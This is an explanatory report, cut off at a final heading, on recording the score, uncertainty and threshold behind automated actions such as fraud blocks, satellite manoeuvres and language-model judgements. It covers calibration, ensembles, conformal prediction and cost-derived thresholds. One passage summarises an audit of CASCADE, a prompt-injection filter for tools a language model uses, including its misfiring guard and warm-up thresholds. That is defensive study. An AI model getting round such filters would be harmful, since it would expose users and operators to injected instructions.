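# Recording the uncertainty and the threshold behind automated actions

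## How a score becomes an automated action

Automated decision systems act on a case without waiting for a person. Banks use them to stop card payments, police forces to flag faces in camera footage, satellite operators to move a craft away from debris, and software firms to decide whether a program may run a command. Most of these systems compute a number, the *score*, from data about the case and compare it with the *threshold*, a value that somebody set beforehand. The action depends on which side of the threshold the score falls. Anyone who later has to judge the action, whether a customer, an auditor or a court, needs to know how uncertain the system was when it acted and which threshold triggered the action, but ordinary logs often leave out one or both.

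### From input to action

For every card payment, a hypothetical bank's model takes the amount, the merchant, the country and the card's recent history as inputs and returns a probability of fraud between 0 and 1. The bank sets two thresholds in its policy, 0.028 and 0.75, taking into account the cost of its mistakes.

| Score | Action |
| --- | --- |
| below 0.028 | the bank allows the payment |
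| from 0.028 up to 0.75 | a reviewer looks at the payment and decides |
| 0.75 and above | the bank blocks the payment automatically |

One payment scores 0.80. That is above 0.75, so the bank blocks it, at 14:02, and no person sees it first.

The payment processor Stripe follows the same chain in Radar, its product for screening merchants' payments. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, each payment gets a risk score from 0 to 99. By default, a score of 65 or more counts as elevated risk, and a score of 75 or more counts as high risk, which Radar blocks. If an error stops Radar from evaluating a payment, Radar marks the risk as unknown, and in Stripe's example the payment goes ahead. A policy therefore needs a rule for payments without a score. Interpreting a number also requires knowing which score it is. Stripe gives card issuers a separate score from 0 to 99, and suggests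 that an issuer might find payments above 20 risky enough to block.

The bank's middle band is a *deferral*, meaning the system hands the case to a person or another process instead of acting on it automatically. The bank creates deferrals by leaving a gap between two thresholds. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, instead trains the model to defer. The model chooses between YES, NO and TBD ("to be decided"), and it learned TBD from training examples with that label. The system still applies thresholds to the model's output, so an operator can send more cases to review without retraining the model.

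A payment deferred to a person may go through before anyone reviews it, or never be reviewed at all. In Radar, a payment that matches a review rule goes through as normal, and the merchant's staff examine it afterwards. According to *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020), fraud teams drop the alerts they have no time for, or put them in a backlog.

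A *false positive* is a legitimate payment that is blocked, and a *false negative* is a fraudulent payment that is allowed. A legitimate payment deferred to the review queue is neither blocked nor allowed yet, so the false-positive rate depends on whether deferrals count as errors. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own filter, CASCADE, which screens text on its way to the software tools that a language model can use, and which allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person. In one configuration, the false-positive rate on 1,521 harmless texts was 11.70% if every referral counted as an error, and 1.51% if only outright blocks did. The same configuration referred 68.5% of all traffic to a human.

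Reviewers make errors too. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, includes a policy that combines analyst review with automatic blocking. Over 20 simulated days, this policy refused about 404 legitimate transfers, about 43 because of the score rule and the other 361 because of the analysts. With the analysts' capacity halved, they reviewed fewer alerts and the total fell to 127, of which 43 still came from the score rule. Real analysts may do better or worse than simulated ones, but a bank that records only its automatic blocks could be missing most of its false positives.

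### Thresholds on uncertainty and thresholds on stakes

"Block if fraud is at least 75% likely" is a threshold on uncertainty, because it depends on the estimated probability of fraud and not on the amount. "Payments above 10,000 need approval" is a threshold on stakes. It depends on how much a mistake would cost, however likely fraud is. The invented bank has only the first kind. If it added the second, a payment of 12,000 would go to a person for approval even if its fraud score were only 0.01.

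Rules based on the amount at stake are common because they are easy to state and need no model. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* suggests that a merchant might review every payment over US$500 and allow every payment under US$5. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026), a proposal for governing the actions of AI agents, gives the example of a financial firm that requires human approval for any operation with an estimated cost above $5.

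Many systems combine the two. One of Stripe's sample rules triggers 3D Secure if the risk level is anything but normal and the amount is above 25 dollars. 3D Secure is an extra step in which the cardholder's bank may ask the customer to confirm their identity. A record of an action taken under this rule needs the risk level, the amount, and the limit for each.

Combined rules also need an order of precedence. If the bank had both kinds of threshold, one rule would block a 12,000 payment that scores 0.80 and another would hold it for approval. In Radar, block rules come before review rules, and an "allow" rule overrides everything else, including Stripe's own risk assessment. A payment with a score of 92 can therefore go through because the merchant wrote a rule that allows all payments from a certain country. Someone who sees only the score and the usual limit of 75 would think the system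 had malfunctioned.

### Why a log line is not enough

Suppose the bank's only record of its block is "payment blocked, 14:02". This shows what happened and when, but not the score, the threshold or whether a model, a fixed rule or a member of staff stopped the payment. The trade publication TechTarget distinguishes an audit trail, which records what happened, when and who did it, from a decision trail, which adds the evidence, the score, any uncertainty the system raised, the rule that applied and the person who owns the decision.

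A *decision record* is the entry that a system stores for one decision, with its inputs, score, uncertainty, threshold and action. Stripe's sample entry for a blocked charge includes a score of 92, a risk level of "highest", that level as the reason for the block, and the fact that Stripe never sent the charge to the card network. It doesn't include the threshold. This hardly matters at 92, which is well above the default limit of 75, but it would matter for a blocked payment with a score of 70. That block could be a mistake, or it could result from an option described in Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, which automatically tightens the blocking threshold when a merchant comes under attack and resets it afterward. Nobody can tell which without knowing the threshold at the time of the decision.

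Chernov tried to measure the difference between a full record and a log. He wrote down six questions that an auditor might ask and tried to answer them from his own decision records and from the log of an admission controller, a program that checks one proposed change to a computer system and accepts or rejects it. He could answer all six from his records, but only two from the log, namely whether the controller had admitted the request and, if not, why. The test somewhat favors his design, because he chose the questions and three of the four that the log couldn't answer concern a choice among several options, which an admission controller never makes.

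The remaining question, whether an auditor can reproduce the decision from the record alone, applies better to the bank. Chernov did this for all ten decisions he tried, but he repeated only the last step, picking the top-ranked option among those that had passed the policy. For the bank, the equivalent is to check that 0.80 is at least 0.75, which doesn't show whether 0.80 was a sensible number.

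Brandes (2026) accepts in *Record Sufficiency* that an ordinary event log is enough when nothing was in doubt. A payment with a one-in-five chance of being legitimate does involve doubt, so it needs a full record.

### Four ways for the block to go wrong

The customer calls the bank, and the payment turns out to be genuine. Perhaps nothing failed. If the bank's scores are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, about 20 of every 100 payments that score 0.80 are legitimate, and the bank's policy is to block all 100. If something did fail, there are four places to look.

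The input may have been wrong. For example, the shop's terminal may have reported the wrong country, or the customer's recent payments may never have reached the model. In that case, 0.80 was a reasonable score for the data the model received. To check, an investigator needs a record of that data to compare with the facts of the payment. A fresh copy from the customer database is not a reliable substitute, because somebody may have corrected the error since.

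Alternatively, the data may have been right and the estimate wrong. If only half of the payments that score around 0.80 turn out to be fraudulent, the model overestimates the probability of fraud at that score. The investigator cannot detect this from a single payment, however well documented, and needs the scores and true outcomes of many payments that went through the same version of the model. *FAA Framework* (2025) notes that card-fraud systems routinely pick some transactions at random for manual review, regardless of score, which gives the bank outcomes for payments that would otherwise have gone unexamined. The stored scores must also be the ones the model produced. Stripe, for example, deliberately changes the score it reports to the merchant for a small subset of payments to measure how well its models perform.

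A bank can measure risk correctly and apply its threshold exactly as written, yet still block too many people or too few because the threshold was badly chosen. Axios' *Block settles with New York for $40 million over compliance failures* (2025) reports that the state's financial regulator alleged the payments company Block stopped bitcoin transfers only if the receiving wallet had more than 10% exposure to terrorism-related transactions. CryptoSlate's *Block Inc faces $40 million fine for lax Bitcoin transactions oversight* adds that the system raised no alert below 1%. These percentages are shares of transactions, not probabilities, but the same reasoning applies. Both outlets describe a complaint about the limits, not about how Block measured exposure, so proof that the software had applied the 10% limit correctly would have been no defence. Such a dispute is about the threshold rationale,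 which covers the costs, data and legal limits behind the number and who approved it.

Finally, the bank may have applied a good threshold incorrectly. The software might have attached another payment's score to this one, or a forgotten rule might have blocked the payment before the model's score was considered. Checking for such errors requires the exact two numbers the software compared, the rule that fired, and the version of the policy in force at 14:02. That evidence can disappear quickly. Radar shows merchants only the past 180 days of changes to their rules, so a merchant investigating a block from eight months ago cannot see there whether the rule has changed since.

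CASCADE is the best-documented case of this last failure, because Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş went through the filter's records one by one. Its block threshold led to 24 blocks among the first 48 texts and none among the next 4,952. Twelve of the blocked texts appeared again later in the run, and the filter sent them to a reviewer instead. This happened because a component supplied the thresholds for each request and used different values during a warm-up period. The records contained neither those thresholds nor the final score that the filter compared with them, so Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could not tell from the records which block threshold applied after the warm-up.

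They had more success identifying the threshold for review. The code contained four candidate values, from 0.36 to 0.49, and they could single out 0.36 only because two adjustments in the software had left clusters of scores at fixed distances below it. They also found that all the later blocks came from a guard that was meant for the system's output but that the software had been running on the input. The guard blocked 23 harmless texts, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password. A log that recorded only "blocked" or "allowed" would not have shown any of this.

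### A record made at the time and an explanation made later

Suppose the block happened in January and the customer complains in March. An engineer runs the payment through the bank's current model, gets 0.81, and replies that the bank blocked the payment because of its high fraud risk. That explanation may be true, but the bank retrained its model in February, so the 0.81 comes from a model that played no part in the decision. The engineer could have written the same reply if a faulty rule had caused the block. An entry stored at 14:02 would hold the original score of 0.80 and the threshold of 0.75, and it would predate the complaint.

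Brandes argues that a record written later may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation. He takes the idea from American administrative law, where courts judge a government agency's action by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those reasons but may not add new ones.

Later investigation is still useful. CASCADE reports that a warm-up period, discovered by reading the code long after the blocks, explained why the thresholds had moved. This explanation was possible because the stored records showed where in the run the blocks had fallen.

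A record made on time can also be false. Brandes built a set of automatic checks for decision records, including one that flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. He concedes that a timestamp is only another statement in the record, and that a false record in the right form passes every check. To verify the bank's entry, somebody has to compare it with the items it cites or with a second record kept by a party the bank does not control.

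## How systems estimate their uncertainty when they act

*Decision-time uncertainty* is how unsure a system was when it acted, based on the information it had then. For the blocked payment, the bank's only figure is the score of 0.80, and how reliable that score is depends on the method that produced it.

### Classifier probabilities and calibration

The bank's model is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, here fraudulent and legitimate payments. It adds up the evidence from its inputs, and a curve converts the total, which can be any number, into a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.50, and a total of about 1.39 becomes 0.80. This takes no extra computation at run time, because the bank needs the score anyway. The score has the form of a probability, but the curve doesn't ensure that 80% of payments scored 0.80 are fraudulent.

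Suppose the bank checks its calibration on 1,000 past payments with known outcomes. This sample has a larger share of high scores than ordinary traffic, and the scores fall into four groups.

| Score | Payments | Fraudulent | Share fraudulent | Gap between score and share | Gap, weighted by group size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 700 | 7 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
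| 0.80 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Of the 100 payments that scored 0.80, only 60 were fraudulent. The bank meant to block payments automatically when fraud was at least 75% likely, so the blocked payment should have gone to a reviewer. The software applied the threshold correctly, but the score didn't mean what the bank thought it did. In a group this small, chance alone could put the observed share anywhere from about 50% to 70% if the true share were 60%, but a true share of 75% is hard to reconcile with this result.

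The usual summary of such a table is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts the cases into groups ("bins") by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed frequency, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = sum over all bins of (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |average score − observed frequency|

For the bank this is 0 + 0.010 + 0.020 + 0.005 = 0.035. Perfect calibration would give 0.

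The ECE is only 0.035, but the error is 0.20 at a score where the bank blocks people's payments. If the bank added 99,000 payments that score 0.01, of which 1% are fraudulent, the ECE would drop to 0.00035, but 40 of every 100 payments blocked at 0.80 would still be legitimate. The choice of bins also affects the ECE. Pooling the groups at 0.80 and 0.90 gives an average score of 0.85 and a fraud share of 0.775, which lowers the ECE from 0.035 to 0.025 without changing any scores. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) use ten bins of equal width in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of language models, and warn that their results are sensitive to this choice.

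A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. Of the 1,000 payments, 192 are fraudulent. A model that gave every payment a fraud probability of 0.192 would have an ECE of 0 but would not separate fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. Researchers therefore often also report the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with fraud counted as 1 and no fraud as 0. Lower scores are better. At a stated probability of 0.80, the squared difference is 0.04 for a fraudulent payment and 0.64 for a legitimate one. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to separate cases, so a better score doesn't prove that calibration improved, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out.

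The bank can correct its scores by *recalibration*, which uses cases with known outcomes to learn a mapping from scores to probabilities. One common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to the data. A cruder method replaces each score with the observed share of fraud among past cases with similar scores, so 0.80 becomes 0.60 if 60% of those cases were fraud. Both methods add negligible work at run time. Most of the work is in collecting outcomes, which the bank must do again when fraudsters change their methods and the old mapping becomes inaccurate.

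*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* treats producing a score, calibrating it and applying a threshold as three separate operations. Confusing them can accidentally change a policy. The bank's threshold of 0.75 refers to a probability of fraud, so the system should compare it with the recalibrated score of 0.60. If engineers had instead chosen 0.75 by testing values on the raw scores until the number of blocked payments looked right, recalibrating the scores without changing the threshold would send many payments to review that the bank had intended to block.

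### Ensembles and prediction sets

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same job, each on a different random sample of the data or from a different random starting point. The system averages their scores and treats their spread as a sign of uncertainty. For example, five models at the bank might score one payment 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, and another 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.98. Both averages are 0.80, so the bank would block both payments, but the models disagree widely about the second, perhaps because the training data contained few payments like it.

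Running five models on every payment takes roughly five times the computing of running one. Close agreement between the models can also be misleading, because they learned from the same records. If staff had wrongly marked many genuine payments as fraud in those records, all five models would overestimate the risk. Their estimates could then cluster tightly around 0.80 when the true fraud rate was 60%.

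*Conformal prediction* replaces the single number with a set of answers that the system cannot rule out. The bank first picks a coverage level, say 90%. For past payments with known outcomes, it then checks the probability the model gave to the true answer. In the table above, that probability was at least 0.60 for 918 of the 1,000 payments, and 0.60 is the highest cut-off that at least 90% of the true answers reach. For each new payment, the system lists every answer to which the model gives 0.60 or more. The payment that scores 0.80 gets the set {fraud}, because "legitimate" has only 0.20. As long as new payments resemble the old ones, about 90% or more of the sets will contain the true answer.

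The method adds only one or two comparisons per payment, and its guarantee doesn't require calibrated scores. But the guarantee holds only on average over all payments. Among payments that score 0.80, the set {fraud} is right only 60% of the time, which is offset by higher accuracy on the easy payments with low scores. At a coverage level of 95%, the cut-off falls to 0.20 and a payment that scores 0.80 gets the set {fraud, legitimate}, which the bank could treat as a reason to call in a reviewer. Anyone reading the set later needs to know which coverage level the bank chose. Related methods use similar guarantees to choose the threshold itself.

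### Estimates from language models

When a language model judges whether a message is a scam or whether a command is safe, it produces text but no separate estimate of how likely that text is to be right. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups the methods for getting this estimate without further training into three families: the probabilities the model assigns to the words in its answer, the agreement between its repeated answers, and the confidence it states when asked.

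A language model writes in small units called tokens, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The simplest estimate of its uncertainty uses the probability of the tokens in its answer. This requires no extra run of the model, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that companies that sell access to models often don't provide these probabilities. The estimate can also mislead, because it measures how likely a particular wording is. "This is fraud" and "The payment is fraudulent" express the same judgement, so its probability is split between them. The model can also assign a high probability to a false statement that repeats a widespread misconception.

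*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a variant that avoids the problem of wording. The model has to write a confidence that begins with "0.", and the method uses the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 8 counts as 0.85 and 9 as 0.95. If the model gives 8 a probability of 0.7 and 9 a probability of 0.3, the estimate is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.88. This keeps information that a single printed digit would lose, but any flaws in how the model states confidence still affect the estimate.

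A system can estimate its uncertainty with any model by measuring agreement between samples. It asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how many answers match. If nine out of ten runs classify a message as a scam, the estimate is 0.9. This takes ten runs for one decision, and a model that has learned something false can repeat it in all ten. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* describes one remedy, comparing answers across models, because different models often make different errors.

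*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* uses both agreement among answers and stated confidence. It takes four answers per question (32 for AIME, a mathematics competition), picks the most common answer, and averages the confidence stated in the runs that gave it. The ECE was 0.176 on questions like those in the training data and 0.305 on other kinds. After fine-tuning with CalibSFT, the paper's method for improving stated confidence, the two figures fell to 0.097 and 0.182. On unfamiliar questions, where reliable uncertainty estimates matter most, even the improved estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average.

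Where token probabilities are unavailable, stated confidence needs the least computation of the three, since it adds only a few tokens to the answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and requested an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, recall of specific words in well-known books, and facts that a model could not look up, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A volunteer with internet access answered the same questions, with one minute for each.

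| ffrench-Constant and colleagues: selected results | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

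Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models scored worse, although all five were right more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little in between, and its confidence had little to do with whether it was right. It was among the newer models tested, so newer models are not necessarily better calibrated.

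These numbers don't transfer directly to a system that approves payments or commands. The test consists of short four-option questions in English, the human baseline is a single person, and the models date from 2025 and early 2026. The size of the differences between models does carry over, so how much to trust a stated 90% depends heavily on which model produced it.

Small models can be worse at stating their confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters were simply asked for a percentage, and more than 90% of the time they gave nearly full confidence, whether they were right or wrong. A threshold on that number would let almost everything through. A measure computed from the token probabilities in a single run was considerably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

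*ConfTuner* (2025) offers one explanation, which is that most language models aren't explicitly trained to state their confidence. ConfTuner trains them to do this with a variant of the Brier score, which rewards the model for writing "67%" when its chance of being right is 0.667. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, cites evidence that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. A company that updates its model to make it more capable may therefore change how often the model is right when it states 90% confidence.

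It is sometimes unclear what a reported confidence refers to. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) instructed fourteen models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they declined to give a factual answer. They did so in 6.9% to 79.6% of these cases, depending on the model. When they didn't, eleven of the models mostly reported 1, and two mostly reported values such as 0.95 to 0.98, probably to express confidence that declining was right. A log entry with "confidence 0.97" next to a refusal could therefore mean the opposite of what its reader assumes. The paper leaves these cases out of its expected calibration error (ECE), because the measure makes sense only if the confidence and the outcome concern the same claim.

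All these figures apply to single answers. A system that acts in many steps can have fairly high confidence in each step and still be likely to make an error in at least one of them.

### Uncertainty that more data would remove

Suppose a fraud model gives two payments the same score of 0.80. The first comes from a card that the customer received last week, so the model has almost no history to use. A longer history might move that score to 0.10 or 0.99. The second comes from a card with ten years of history, and purchases of its kind turn out to be fraudulent four times out of five. Its score would stay about the same however many more records of the same sort the bank collected.

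Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty *epistemic*, which comes from imperfect knowledge, and the second *aleatory*, which comes from real variation in the cases. With the new card, it makes sense for the bank to get more information before acting, for instance by asking the customer to confirm the payment. With the old card, more payment history won't help, so the bank has to weigh the consequences of the two possible mistakes. A phone call might settle that case too, since the customer knows something that no payment record contains, so what counts as irreducible depends on which data the bank can get. A single probability doesn't show the difference between the two kinds, because both cases come out as 0.80. The spread of an ensemble can give some indication of it, if the models don't share the same gap in their data.

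Satellite operators have argued for years about what happens when one number represents both kinds of uncertainty. When two objects in orbit approach each other, software estimates how far apart they will pass and how uncertain their positions are, and computes a probability of collision from the two. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the operator moves the satellite. Past a certain point, worse tracking data lowers the computed probability and so makes operators less cautious, an effect called *probability dilution*.

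*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) explains why the calculated probability of a collision between two orbiting objects can rise and then fall as uncertainty about their positions grows. The possible positions of one object relative to the other form a cloud, densest at the best estimate. The objects collide if the true position lies within a small circle whose radius R is their combined size, so the probability of collision is the share of the cloud inside that circle. If the best estimate is a clear miss and the cloud is small, almost none of it reaches the circle. As the cloud grows, more of it falls inside the circle and the probability rises. If the cloud keeps growing, it becomes so thin that the share inside the circle shrinks again.

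Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the probability has a ceiling. For a round cloud whose width (standard deviation) is S, the ceiling is

highest possible probability = 1 − exp(−R² ÷ 2S²)

When S is ten times R, the computed probability of a collision is at most 0.005, so the operator will compute a confidence of at least 99.5% that the satellite is safe, even if the two objects are about to collide. Balch and colleagues add that S is normally more than ten times R, because satellites are metres across and the uncertainty about their positions is usually hundreds of metres.

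They then calculated how often a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, which a NASA team used to mark high-risk approaches, would catch a real head-on collision. It would catch 91.2% of them when the uncertainty S is ten times the combined radius R, and 64.8% when S is twenty times R. Above about 34 times, it would catch none, because the highest probability the calculation can give is below the threshold. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, this happens once the uncertainty exceeds only about 170 metres. The calculation assumes that the uncertainty is equal in every direction and that tracking errors are random, which is simpler than reality, but the upper limit on the probability doesn't depend on fine details.

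Hejduk, Snow and Newman of the NASA team answer this criticism in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* (2019). They accept that a low probability from poor data does not prove safety. In their analogy, if all that is known about two cars is that they are somewhere in a large car park, they are unlikely to be side by side, but this does not show that they are far apart. For one event in their archive, the computed probability was 6.9 in 10 million, far below the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000. When they kept the estimated miss distance but reduced the uncertainty, as better tracking might have done, the probability rose to as much as 4.6 in 10,000, above the threshold.

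Even so, they recommend acting on the plain probability. Manoeuvres carry risks and interrupt a satellite's work, so they want evidence that a manoeuvre is needed before making one. They also note that operators already accept the risk from objects too small to track, which make up about 95% of those that could destroy a satellite. For about 11,000 past approaches to twelve NASA satellites, acting on the plain probability two days ahead would have required 48 manoeuvres. Using the highest probability that better data might have produced would have required 95. A method based on Balch's work, which keeps a minimum separation between the satellite and the uncertainty cloud, would have required 364.

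The disagreement is mostly about which side bears the burden of proof, which the mathematics can't settle. Both positions, however, support recording the quality of the tracking data along with the probability. Hejduk and colleagues themselves label a low probability "safe" if the tracking data are good and "no conclusion" if they are poor. The satellite stays on course in both cases, so a reader cannot tell them apart from a log that contains only the probability. NASA's handbook for satellite operators also recommends checking whether the tracking data are good enough to act on, as a separate step from computing the probability.

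SpaceX, which runs the largest satellite constellation, uses a far lower threshold. In its July 2026 report to the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator that licenses its satellites, SpaceX (2026) states that its satellites manoeuvre when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. According to Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, an autonomous system starts these manoeuvres. The satellites made 207,152 of them in the six months to the end of May 2026. SpaceX also applies criteria based on miss distance, but it doesn't give their values in its answer on manoeuvres.

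To justify the threshold, that answer calls it "very conservative" and compares it with an industry standard of 1 in 10,000. It gives no calculation for choosing 3 in 10 million over, say, 1 in 10 million. An earlier SpaceX report used similar language about a threshold of 1 in 100,000.

Probability dilution would be one argument for a very low threshold. With a combined radius of five metres and an uncertainty of one kilometre, the formula above gives no approach a collision probability as high as 1 in 10,000, so the standard threshold would fail to flag every head-on collision. A threshold of 3 in 10 million would catch about 98% of them, but it would also trigger a great many manoeuvres for objects that would have passed safely.

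A lower threshold doesn't help if the stated uncertainty is wrong. SpaceX complains that some other operators publish uncertainties that are too optimistic. A cloud that is too small can make a dangerous approach look like a clear miss, giving a low computed probability even without dilution.

### A model with "not enough evidence" as an answer

If a single number cannot distinguish "probably not" from "I can't tell", a system can have a separate output for "I can't tell". *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) examines programs that judge from camera images how well a robot is doing its task. In one type of test, most of these programs reported progress even when no camera showed the task. The paper argues that they should report insufficient evidence separately from a low score.

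EvaluatorDPT, a model by Chandrasekaran, answers YES, NO or TBD. It reads up to 128 tokens of text with BERT, an older and fairly small language model, and assigns a probability to each answer. Its roughly 419,000 training examples come mainly from public collections of sentence pairs. The right answer is YES if the first sentence supports the second, NO if it contradicts the second, and TBD if it does neither. For example, knowing that a manager approved one new project doesn't establish that the manager approved all of them.

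EvaluatorDPT was right on 82.6% of 44,597 test cases. It was weakest on TBD, the class for cases with insufficient evidence. It answered YES or NO in 2,872 of the 14,064 TBD cases, or about 20%. Chandrasekaran considers these the riskiest errors because they turn an open question into an action. The model's confidence was also fairly high when it made them, averaging 0.74 in the 1,729 cases where it answered YES instead of TBD.

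The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.034 on a separate validation set of 44,404 cases. A second script, run on the same model and data, gave 0.041. The paper reports the two figures separately and attributes the lower one to its own binning method. Both are respectable, but someone comparing 0.034 from one year with 0.041 from the next could easily conclude that the model had got worse.

It is less clear whether learning TBD as a third answer helps. When Chandrasekaran forced the same outputs into YES or NO, performance averaged over the three classes fell from 0.825 to 0.495. A drop was inevitable because TBD is the right answer in almost a third of the test cases. A fairer test would compare EvaluatorDPT with a model trained only on YES and NO that defers when its confidence is low, which Chandrasekaran lists as future work. The test cases are also pairs of sentences, mostly from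 general collections, not payments or requests for approval. Chandrasekaran states that each new field needs its own validation and calibration.

A TBD can also arise in two ways. If the model gives TBD a probability of 0.90, it is confident that the evidence is insufficient. If it gives YES 0.40, NO 0.35 and TBD 0.25, it is unsure which answer is right, and a rule that requires at least 0.50 for any answer will also return TBD. A reviewer who sees only the final label can't tell whether to look for missing evidence or reread the existing evidence.

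The format of a question can also affect how often general-purpose language models choose an "unknown" option. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), they chose it for 34.5% of true-or-false questions but for at most 7.4% of questions with four options. When the option was removed, they got between 52.5% and 83.4% of the questions they had marked "unknown" right, where guessing would give 50%, so part of their apparent uncertainty came from the format. EvaluatorDPT is a different kind of model, but anyone who deploys a third answer should test whether rephrasing the input changes how often the system gives it.

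### What to store so that the number keeps its meaning

Every estimate needs to be stored with the name and exact version of the method that produced it, the date the method was last calibrated, and the data used to calibrate it. The other details to record depend on the method.

| Estimate | What to store with it |
| --- | --- |
| Classifier probability | the raw score, the recalibrated probability if there is one, and the version of the mapping between them |
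| Ensemble | the score from each model, not only the average |
| Conformal set | the set, the coverage level and the cut-off |
| Token probability | the prompt and the tokens that the estimate covers |
| Agreement between samples | the number of runs, the randomness setting and the rule for deciding that two answers match |
| Stated confidence | the exact wording of the request, and whether the number refers to the answer or to the decision not to answer |
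| Collision probability | the miss distance, the position uncertainty and the combined size of the objects |
| Learned third answer | the probabilities of all the answers |

The version matters most when the system relies on a model run by another company, because that company may replace the model without changing its name. A reference to the full calibration table is better than the ECE alone. The bank's ECE of 0.035, for example, looks reassuring, but the problem appears only in the table's row for 0.80.

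Dates show what the bank could have known. If it had the table before 14:02, it blocked the payment on a score that its own data had already shown was too high. If it drew up the table only after the customer complained, 0.80 was its honest estimate at the time. In both cases, the bank should keep the 0.80 on which it acted and add the corrected 0.60 beside it as a later, dated entry.

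## How a threshold can be derived

The hypothetical bank calculated its two thresholds, 0.028 and 0.75, from what its mistakes and its reviews cost.

### Thresholds from costs

Suppose each fraudulent payment the bank allows costs it 180 on average (L, for loss), mostly in refunds. Each legitimate payment it blocks costs 20 (C), in calls from angry customers and customers who switch to another card. Correct decisions cost nothing. A review costs 5 (R) in staff time, and we assume for now that the reviewer is always right.

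If the bank had no reviewers, it would have two options for a payment whose probability of fraud is p. Allowing it would cost p × L on average, and blocking it would cost (1 − p) × C. Blocking is cheaper once p exceeds

C ÷ (C + L) = 20 ÷ 200 = 0.10

Blocking payments breaks even when nine in ten of them are legitimate, because nine wrongful blocks cost 180, as much as one missed fraud. The common default threshold of 0.5 would be right only if the two mistakes cost the same.

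A reviewer gives the bank a third option, which costs 5 whatever the probability of fraud.

| Probability of fraud | Average cost of allowing | Cost of review | Average cost of blocking | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.80 | 5 | 19.80 | allow |
| 0.10 | 18 | 5 | 18 | review |
| 0.60 | 108 | 5 | 8 | review |
| 0.80 | 144 | 5 | 4 | block |

Allowing is better than review when p × L is less than R, so the lower threshold is R ÷ L = 5 ÷ 180 = 0.028. Blocking is better than review when (1 − p) × C is less than R, so the upper threshold is 1 − R ÷ C = 1 − 5 ÷ 20 = 0.75.

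The loss from fraud, L, doesn't appear in the upper formula because a reviewer would stop a fraudulent payment anyway. An automatic block saves only the cost of the review. If fraud losses doubled, the lower threshold would fall to 0.014 and the bank should review some of the payments it now allows, but it would have no reason to block more payments automatically.

Both limits depend on the price of a review. At R = 10 they are 0.056 and 0.50, so the bank reviews fewer payments. At R = 18 both limits are 0.10, the threshold without review, and the middle band disappears. Above that price, review costs more than the cheaper of the other two options for every payment.

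This assumes that p is the true probability. If the true probability is 0.60 for payments that score 0.80, as the bank's calibration table suggested, blocking a payment with that score costs the bank 3 more on average than reviewing it.

The costs also have to fit the payment. For a payment of 12,000, the loss from fraud might be close to 12,000 rather than 180, which would lower the lower threshold to about 0.0004. At a score of 0.01, allowing that payment would cost 120 on average, far more than a review. A rule that sends every payment above 10,000 to a person is a rough version of this calculation. The probability of fraud and the loss from it may also be linked, for example if fraudsters prefer expensive goods. *The threshold model revisited*, which covers the medical version of the derivation, treats such a link as a separate case.

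### Chow's rule and the medical thresholds

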